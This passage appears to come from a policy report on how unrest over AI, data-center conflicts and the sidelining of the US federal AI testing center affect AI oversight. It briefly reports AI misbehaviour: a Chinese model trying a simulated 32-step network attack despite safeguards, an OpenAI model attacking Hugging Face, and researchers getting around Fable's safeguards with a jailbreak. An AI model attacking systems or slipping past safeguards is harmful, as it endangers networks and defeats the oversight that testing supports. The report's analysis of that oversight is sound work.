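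CSIS also reports that vandals had destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped license plate cameras by early September 2026. This is weak evidence of anger at AI, since the vandals may have objected to police surveillance. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas, according to CSIS, were adding antisemitic messages to the campaign against data centers. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes a rise in online threats against policymakers and companies involved in new data centers. The most common threat was to sabotage the buildings. Online threats take little effort to make, so their number is a poor guide to how many attacks will follow.

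### A theory of why AI might provoke violence

Most research on AI and terrorism asks how terrorists might use AI. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, asks instead whether AI could give people reasons to turn violent. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, summarizes his theory, which divides the grievances into three domains:

- The economic order, which includes lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burden on communities that host data centers.
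- State and institutional power, which includes governments' failure to regulate AI and their use of it for surveillance and war.
- The social and personal fabric, which includes isolation, the loss of an occupation that gave someone standing, and direct harm from chatbots.

In this theory, two further conditions make violence more likely. Veilleux-Lepage calls the first an accountability gap. If software denies a sick man's benefits claim, the official who signs the letter did not make the decision, and the engineers who designed the software have never heard of him. He cannot tell whom to blame, so he may attack a visible target, such as an executive, a councilor or a building. The second condition, the tempo problem, is that AI changes people's lives faster than courts, regulators and retraining programs can respond. People may then conclude that they cannot get redress lawfully.

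The theory has some historical support. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s when they had no other remedy, and some opponents of nuclear power turned to sabotage after police used force against their protests. But Veilleux-Lepage has not tested the theory on a representative set of cases, and he does not claim to predict how much violence will occur. Hundreds of millions of people live with the grievances he lists, and only a few have attacked anyone. He replies that grievances are necessary for such violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it means a peaceful town with many grievances does not count against the theory.

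The Indianapolis shooting does not clearly fit the accountability gap theory, because Gibson had backed the data center publicly and residents knew it. He could be seen as a substitute for a distant company, but a theory that fits both responsible officials and substitutes would fit almost any target. A better test would compare towns where residents could stop a project with towns where a court or state law prevented them. If the theory is right, threats and violence should be more common in the second group, even when the projects are similar.

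### Saline Township

Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan, has about 2,300 residents and a five-member board. The developer Related Digital planned a 1.4-gigawatt data center there for OpenAI and Oracle, 56 times the 25-megawatt cap that many communities adopted in November. The township resisted, and the developer sued. According to Gizmodo, the township then accepted a settlement that let the project go ahead.

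Saline Township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in tears at the end of a meeting on May 13, 2026. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she said, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*. One person had threatened to tar and feather her. Four weeks later James Marion, who believed he was the township's longest-serving supervisor, also resigned. He was facing a recall effort, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Board Changes Leadership After Supervisor Resigns* (2026), but in his farewell remarks he said only that the job had been "good and bad".

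The township lost two of its five board members within two weeks, but its government kept working. On the night Marion left, the board appointed a new supervisor and a new treasurer, and Zink was expected to help with the handover. The new supervisor had been a trustee, and the board had 45 days to fill the vacant trustee seat. In July the township approved a much smaller tax break for the data center than the one proposed, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). The board probably could not have done this if it had been too frightened or disorganized to bargain.

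The lawsuit did more than the threats to stop Saline Township from carrying out its decision. The township gave in to the developer before Zink resigned, because a community of 2,300 people could hardly afford to lose the case. An AI regulator with a handful of lawyers would be at a similar disadvantage if it tried to keep a large company's model off the market, whether or not anyone was protesting.

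### Effects on other local governments

Dorr, Michigan, also lost an official, as Saline Township did. Schultz reports in *Dorr planning chairman resigns* that the chairman of the planning commission gave up all his township posts after a health scare brought on by stress. He had served on the commission since 2015, so Dorr lost more than a decade of experience. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials in a growing national conflict. But these are individual cases, and without a national survey like the one Ward and colleagues used for health departments, we can't tell what share of officials have received threats.

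Data centers also take up time at local board meetings. 404 Media reported that a meeting in Ypsilanti Township, where the board promised to fight a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, lasted three hours. A part-time board that spends three hours on one project must meet more often or postpone other business. This probably hurts its other work, but a long meeting alone does not prove that a board neglected anything.

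Some local governments use moratoriums to reduce the pressure. In July 2026, Augusta Township in Michigan gave initial approval to a data center moratorium of four to six months, with an option to extend it. The chair of its planning commission said the purpose was to allow time to write an ordinance, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Federal AI testers have no comparable power to stop the release of new models while they write better tests.

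A small government can struggle to write good rules even with more time. National Law Review reports that critics consider the common limit of 20 to 25 megawatts hard to measure and based on outdated figures for the size of an average data center. Developers have an interest in making that criticism, but few towns employ an electrical engineer who could answer it.

AI-written comments could add to planning boards' workload. Hammond expects automated requests to overwhelm courts and regulators, and a planning board looks even easier to overwhelm. If a township planner needs five minutes to read and file each public comment, a hundred comments take a little over eight hours and a thousand take 83, or about two working weeks. Residents could produce a thousand objections with a chatbot in an evening, and a developer could produce as many letters of support. The planner might use AI to group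 similar comments, though, which would take far less time. This burden is plausible but not yet documented. Zink blamed threats for her resignation, and the chairman in Dorr blamed stress.

### Police monitoring

The conflict has also drawn the attention of police and intelligence agencies. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo says a growing number of these reports appear to connect opposition to AI with possible domestic terrorism. One report from New York predicted that over the next five years AI might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest". Another from western Pennsylvania warned that extremists, criminals or foreign states might target data centers.

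After the shooting in Indianapolis, police have good reason to pay attention to threats against officials who approve data centers, but they may be watching far more people than those who make threats. In Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'*, Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, calls the underlying reports of suspicious activity "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe vague or innocent behavior. CSIS recommends protecting vulnerable people and buildings without treating peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalization.

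The leaked reports show that agencies spent staff time on the subject, but not how much. The effect on legitimacy is also uncertain. Residents who learn that police are monitoring their campaign may well stop trusting the government, and Abrams fears that treating the matter only as a national security issue will make violence more likely. That fits Veilleux-Lepage's theory, though it would be hard to separate distrust caused by monitoring from earlier distrust. In 2025, only 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time.

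### Unrest or ordinary democracy

Most of this conflict looks like democracy working as intended. Residents came to meetings, collected signatures and voted. According to Mother Jones, citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026) describes two municipalities that took opposite positions in the same week. Planet Detroit (2026) reports that Lyon Township's board unanimously blocked the drainage easements that a huge data center needed.

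Voters also replaced incumbents by lawful means. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium. Many issues affect a Senate or governor's race, so neither result proves that data centers decided it. The local recalls are more direct evidence. Voters removed the mayor and two council members in Piqua, Ohio, and the mayor of Yukon, Oklahoma. Tom's Hardware says these officials had supported bans on data centers, but this is probably a mistake for supporting data centers, given how people voted elsewhere.

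The objection is right about most of the 41 ballot measures and the Senate race. Every election has a losing side, and losing a vote does not in itself damage a government. A few hundred restrictions and some angry meetings do not disrupt ordinary government in a country of this size.

The threats are different because they can take a decision away from voters. In Saline Township, residents were already using a lawful route, the recall. None of the recall petitions that the county election commission approved in May named Zink, and voters might have kept her, but threats made her the first to leave. The remaining board members chose her replacement, and residents complained that they had too little say in filling the vacancies.

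Winning a vote may also calm people only if it changes what happens. CSIS considers it a warning sign of violence when people believe that protests and elections cannot stop the technology. The November votes gave opponents good reason to think that elections work, but that confidence may not last where an approved project goes ahead despite the vote.

### The distance between town boards and AI testers

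Damage to town boards does not weaken the kind of AI oversight that matters most here, which is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Towns decide what companies may do with land, water and power. Different staff do the testing, under different laws and with a different budget. If every planning commissioner in Michigan resigned, government testers could still check whether a new model can help design a pathogen.

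The conflict could still affect the testers indirectly, but restrictions on data centers would have to be much more severe to cause the shortage of computing power in Barak's scenario. The 2.3 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware lists as delayed are about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due by 2027.

A more immediate concern is that the conflict could draw political attention away from overseeing AI. President Trump responded to public anger by making data centers pay an "energy dividend" to local communities and by getting technology companies and utilities to promise that households would not bear the costs. These measures address electricity bills and the burden on neighbors, but they give no one more power to test AI models. Politicians who have dealt with their voters' main complaint may feel that they have dealt with AI. But more than half of midterm voters told pollsters that AI and data centers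 were a major or crucial factor in their vote, and candidates who won on the issue might go on to support broader AI laws.

The risk to testers would grow if the federal government overrode local limits to speed up construction. Residents would then direct more of their anger at Washington. Even now, only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, one of the lowest shares in the world, according to polling that Abrams cites. The federal testing center is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. People who had watched Washington force a data center on their town might not believe it when it said a model was safe.

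## The American federal AI testing center, 2023–2026

The federal AI testing center lost two directors in 2026 and had to stop publishing assessments of AI models, at least for a time. Neither crowds nor angry voters visibly contributed to this. The center does the work that unrest is claimed to weaken, so its experience is the most direct evidence of how an AI oversight body can lose capacity. But several important details come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

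### From safety to innovation

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Explaining the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

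The center's priorities also changed. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed them as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The testing probably changed less than this list suggests, because the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to evaluate. Although the center is supposed to judge American technology, the page also gives it the job of guarding that technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

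### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the center's director for about four days. Accounts of why he left differ. Commerce officials told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction", and her sources said it made that decision while Burns was still being onboarded. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

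A government could reasonably worry about a director judging his former employer. But Burns had also worked for Anthropic's main rival, and neither account mentions any fault in his work.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), although the department's April statement to Mitchell did not mention this. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

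### The halt to published assessments

On June 2, 2026, between Fall's appointment and his resignation, Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies the lead in testing AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified testing process and decide which models it would cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. These details come from a senator's letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

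A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. One of those officials was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

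The center can publish its conclusions without explaining, for example, how a model broke into a network. Withholding such details is reasonable, since they could help an attacker do the same. Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume "to the extent possible" because open findings help companies and outside researchers improve their own tests.

The halt was not complete. On July 17, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and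 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

Both reports were about Chinese models, and an administration competing with China has good reason to publicize those models' weaknesses. Even these reports may have been incomplete. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI plan had asked for (Khanna 2026). Any missing assessments of American models matter more for frontier AI oversight, because those models are the most capable.

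In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Some joint work still came out, including a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the center, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. The test came out 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership.

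### A third name and a line to the White House

In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Government agencies then adopted the term. By September 30 NIST had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), and by October 12 the testing center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

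That day, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The source for the plan was an unnamed White House official. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. That invitation would have come around the time of Burns's removal.

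On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center's connection to the White House was an informal one, in which officials at the center had recently received a request to report to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The two news reports may describe different stages of the same arrangement. Budd's June letter gives both reports some indirect support, because he addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios rather than to Lutnick, whose department contains the center.

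Neither report gives an example of a White House official changing a finding. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear this could happen, perhaps to please the AI industry. An informal arrangement would make it hard for Congress to find out, since there may be no written instructions to request. Comparing the center's results with UK AISI's could expose a distorted finding, but the public can compare them only when both are published.

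### Budget and staff compared with Britain's

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Spread over two years, the loan brings the center's funding to about $15 million a year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

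Associated Press says the center's funding is about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much money as the center. The ratios differ mainly because Associated Press counts only the center's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer includes the loan, which brings the total to $15 million. The first ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million and the second just under $90 million, so the table uses an estimate of about $85 million, which roughly fits both.

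| Funding for the American center | Per year | Share of UK AISI's estimated budget |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal years 2024–2026 | $10m | 12% |
| Appropriation plus loan | $15m | 18% |
| House bill | $20m | 24% |
| Amount its sponsor thinks the center needs | $100m | 118% |

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American center, according to Transformer. If it has almost six times the money, it can spend perhaps one and a half to two times as much per employee, whether on salaries, computing time or contractors. If a specialist cost the American center $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office costs, the center's appropriation would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing time.

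The British institute also seems to have more influence on developers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from the American center (Transformer). The American center may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies chose not to include or that it reported privately. UK AISI also publishes research, including cyber tests of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

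UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. Its influence comes partly from its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, and partly from its work with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The American center, by contrast, had only a marginal role in the government's June decision to block Anthropic's models, though it had apparently tested one of them days earlier. Transformer reports that NIST's parent department made that decision after a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet members.

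### Why a small testing body is fragile

No statute establishes the center or defines its duties. One commerce secretary created it and another changed its name and mission, so a third could presumably close it without Congress's approval. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national standards. AI developers can decline to submit their models to the center, and neither they nor other agencies have to act on its findings.

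Companies can also choose other testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms, whose access they can limit. The companies that signed September's White House accord also agreed to work with outside auditors, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told Associated Press that this leaves the role of government testing unclear. A developer might still prefer the center for its links to intelligence agencies, which know things about weapons and foreign hackers that private auditors do not. In May 2026, however, the Commerce Department removed web pages about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer.

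Hiring is hard even when nobody interferes. Kratsios told a House committee in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented specialists to work in government for limited "tours of duty". This could bring in people who would never accept a permanent government salary, but the center would have to keep replacing them. A specialist who expects to return to industry might also hesitate to offend a future employer.

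Burns's removal probably made recruitment harder. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at one of a few companies. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he tried to make models behave as their developers intended. If people can lose a government post within days because they once worked at a particular company, fewer will risk giving up a good position for one. The halt to publication may have discouraged other candidates, because researchers build their careers partly on published work.

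Replacing a tester is harder than filling most government jobs because the methods keep changing. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, might book the right flight but do something harmful in the process. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier tests would check only the final booking and miss the harmful action. Testers now need to examine every step the agent took, and there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world.

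A small staff can also lose whole skills. Suppose an office needs n different skills, k people have each skill, nobody has more than one, and each person has a probability p of leaving in a given year. If departures are independent, the probability that the office loses at least one skill completely is

1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ

For an invented office that needs eight skills, the results are:

| Chance that each person leaves within a year | Two people per skill | Six people per skill |
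|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |

Tripling the staff makes the office far safer at ordinary rates of departure. The lower row roughly represents either a political crisis or a system of two-year tours of duty, under which about half the staff would leave each year. Planned departures are less dangerous because replacements can start before the people they replace leave. In a crisis, departures would not be independent, since close colleagues often leave together, so the risk would be higher than the table shows, particularly for the larger office.

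The three officials whom the administration reportedly planned to move to the White House would still work in government, but the center would lose at least some of their time.

### What caused the trouble

If the Post's account is right, Burns lost his job because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The halt to publication followed a contest over which officials would control AI testing. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the June order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work the center was already doing.

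The winners then disagreed with each other. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and that Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Meanwhile, the White House was losing technical advisers of its own. In July it announced Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of cybersecurity weaknesses across the government, but did not list the center as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

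Security worries also played a part. The Journal linked the halt to concern that Mythos and other advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. More capable models gave officials a reason to want control of testing, one they had lacked when the center was an obscure part of a standards agency. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

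None of these explanations involves unrest. Burns was removed in April 2026, the same month as the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Sam Altman's home, but none of the reporting connects the removal to either attack. Public anxiety about AI was growing, and it may have made control of testing more attractive to ambitious officials. That is speculation, though, and it would be an effect of anxiety rather than unrest.

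The center's experience is good evidence that a government can easily sideline such a body. A dismissal, an instruction to stop publishing and a long vacancy were enough, without a new law, a budget cut or a court case. The center still tested models, but its findings had less effect. Any president could use the same methods, including one whom unrest brought to power, but the center's history gives no reason to think that unrest is more likely to produce a president who would use them.

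### Whether closeness to the president could help

The Associated Press reports that some people think moving the testers closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Testing matters only if someone acts on the results, and in June officials in the White House and the cabinet, not at NIST, were deciding whether to restrict Anthropic's models. Kratsios, one of the two officials who would supervise the testers, told Congress in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

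UK AISI gives this argument some support, since Leung works for both the institute and the prime minister. But the institute also has its own large budget, and it publishes its research, so others can see its work too. In the United States, the reported move came after publication was halted and while the center had no permanent director. By November the move had brought no reported increase in funding.

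The two readings are compatible, because the center could gain influence over decisions while losing independence in its findings. A president might listen more closely to testers he controls. But findings he could suppress would be less useful to everyone else, including a company trying to fix its model or a foreign government deciding whether to allow the model.

### Congress and the center's legal status

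Congress has been friendlier to the center than the White House has. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the center in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to approve the actual spending each year.

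Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer's sources point to a House rule that kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on hiring technical experts. The cap could limit the center as much as its budget does, since extra money is of little use if the center cannot hire more testers.

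The bill has support well beyond Obernolte's party. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that the center has the right focus but too little capacity. OpenAI has also called for a stronger center. The week of the July hearing, OpenAI disclosed that its model had attacked Hugging Face, and Obernolte cited the disclosure at the hearing as proof that the center's work was urgent. The attack drew more attention to the center but did not immediately increase its budget.

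Legal status would make the center harder to abolish and might help it attract staff who want job security, but it would have prevented little of what happened in 2026. A president could very probably still dismiss the director after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and companies could still choose whether to submit their models. Protecting publication would require a clear legal duty to publish, with a narrow exception for dangerous details that officials could not use to withhold everything.

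Some legislators want to go further. H.R. 9363 would require a study of whether the center should leave NIST and have more authority. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats objected to this. Members have also discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's duty to promote business can conflict with safety. Energy already has supercomputers and national security expertise, but another move would slow the center's work while its staff settled into a new department.

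Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9363 before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lofgren's support suggests that Democratic control need not hurt the bill. But it will have to compete for committee time with the investigations that incoming chairs have promised into AI companies, data centers, chip exports and the White House's ties to the industry.

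## Dependence on AI for crisis response

Unrest could also weaken AI oversight by making governments more dependent on AI companies. Suppose mass layoffs set off months of protest. The police buy facial recognition software, and the benefits office uses a language model to process a surge in claims. The army relies on AI to protect its networks, and ministers hope AI investment will end the recession. Then government testers report that the newest model from one of these suppliers is dangerous. Withdrawing it would interrupt the government's work, so ministers hesitate and the model stays in use.

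Economists have good evidence from China that unrest leads governments to buy AI. There is much less evidence that governments are more lenient toward the companies they buy from, and most of it comes from the US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026.

### Police purchases after unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. It combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news, with 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies hired companies that make facial-recognition AI. Those contracts were selected from nearly three million government contracts. One, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

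They then estimated, for each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) and each quarter,

Aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β Uᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + controls

Uᵢₜ is the unrest in prefecture i in quarter t, and Aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the number of security AI contracts the prefecture signed in the next quarter. αₜ removes anything that affected the whole country in that quarter, and γᵢ removes lasting differences between prefectures. The controls include local income and government revenue. β is the effect of unrest on purchases.

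A fast-changing city might have both more protests and more interest in new technology, which would make β misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in protest caused by the weather. A thunderstorm affects whether people gather in the street but should have little to do with a police department's plans to buy software.

1. They collected 18 daily weather measurements for each prefecture, such as rain, thunder and wind speed.
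2. They combined these measurements with one another and with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day, since weather matters most when people are already inclined to protest. A statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest.
3. They added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and checked whether it led to more purchases in the next one.

In the simple comparison, an increase in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, was followed by an increase in contracts of 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Using the weather raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But that method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was only 0.24, so the true effect may well be closer to the simple comparison. Purchases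 were hardly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This could make a department more dependent on its software, because it would have fewer people to send out if the software failed.

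### Later protests and the suppliers' growth

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it cannot show whether it reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest increased when the weather was favorable for it. The increase was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more AI, and more than half smaller where they had both more AI and more cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools.

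This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a police force owned was not a matter of chance, and the effect of AI was only marginally significant in two of the four versions of the test. The researchers also do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

The contracts helped the suppliers grow. In the two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of them were for commercial customers. These companies also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where few firms export. One explanation is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of surveillance video, which they can use to improve other products.

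Unrest therefore made local governments in China better able to control crowds, and it probably strengthened the companies that helped them. The study did not measure whether officials were then more lenient with those companies, but there is reason to doubt that they were. Police could replace most suppliers, because 1,095 companies won at least one security contract. Beraja and colleagues also note that the state can violate the property rights of even China's most successful entrepreneurs.

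### Countries that import surveillance systems

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) report this in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, using data on 1,636 cross-border sales of surveillance AI by companies from 2008 to 2021, of which 250 came from China and 215 from the United States. The importing countries' purchases of other advanced technology from abroad did not rise in years of unrest, and their imports of surveillance AI had not been rising beforehand.

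The purchases coincided with less fair elections and more biased media, but this does not prove that the cameras caused the decline. A government might both buy surveillance systems and harass the opposition because it is losing control. The measure of unrest is also very broad, since it counts investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

Mature democracies did not import more surveillance AI from China when they had unrest. Some places have refused the technology altogether. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) cites San Francisco, which banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019 over concerns about surveillance and privacy. The ban shows that democratic politics can prevent such purchases as well as prompt them, though one city's decision does not show what a national government would do during months of rioting.

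The companies in these studies mostly sell face-matching software, not frontier AI. A police force can compare several face-matching products on the same photographs, but few governments could easily compare or replace the small number of leading general-purpose models.

### The block on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government shut down two frontier models that parts of the government and many critical businesses wanted to use. It did so because it feared cyberattacks, not because of unrest, so the episode is evidence only about whether a government will restrain a company whose products it needs.

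Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company at first shared it only with selected institutions. Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, for a smaller group of cybersecurity users, was the same model with some of those safeguards removed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The Defense Department declares Anthropic a supply chain risk |
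| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive warns the White House about Fable's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets about 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Anthropic begins to restore general access |

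Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that the problem deserved attention, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access*. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the exchange said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The next day Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Cai and Haslett (2026), citing unnamed sources in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, reported that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

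Anthropic did not withdraw it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the company an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and suspended access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers the same day.

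US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use Anthropic's models. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he relied on a 2018 export control law that the Commerce Department had never used in this way. Specialists doubted that the law applied, because customers use the models remotely and export rules do not cover remote access.

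The order was an exercise of what Mann calls despotic power. An official removed a product from the market in an evening, under a law that may not have allowed it, and the company obeyed. The government did much worse at establishing the facts. Its own testing center had evaluated Fable before release but had little say in the decision. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had presented only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past a model's safeguards in some circumstances but not in general.

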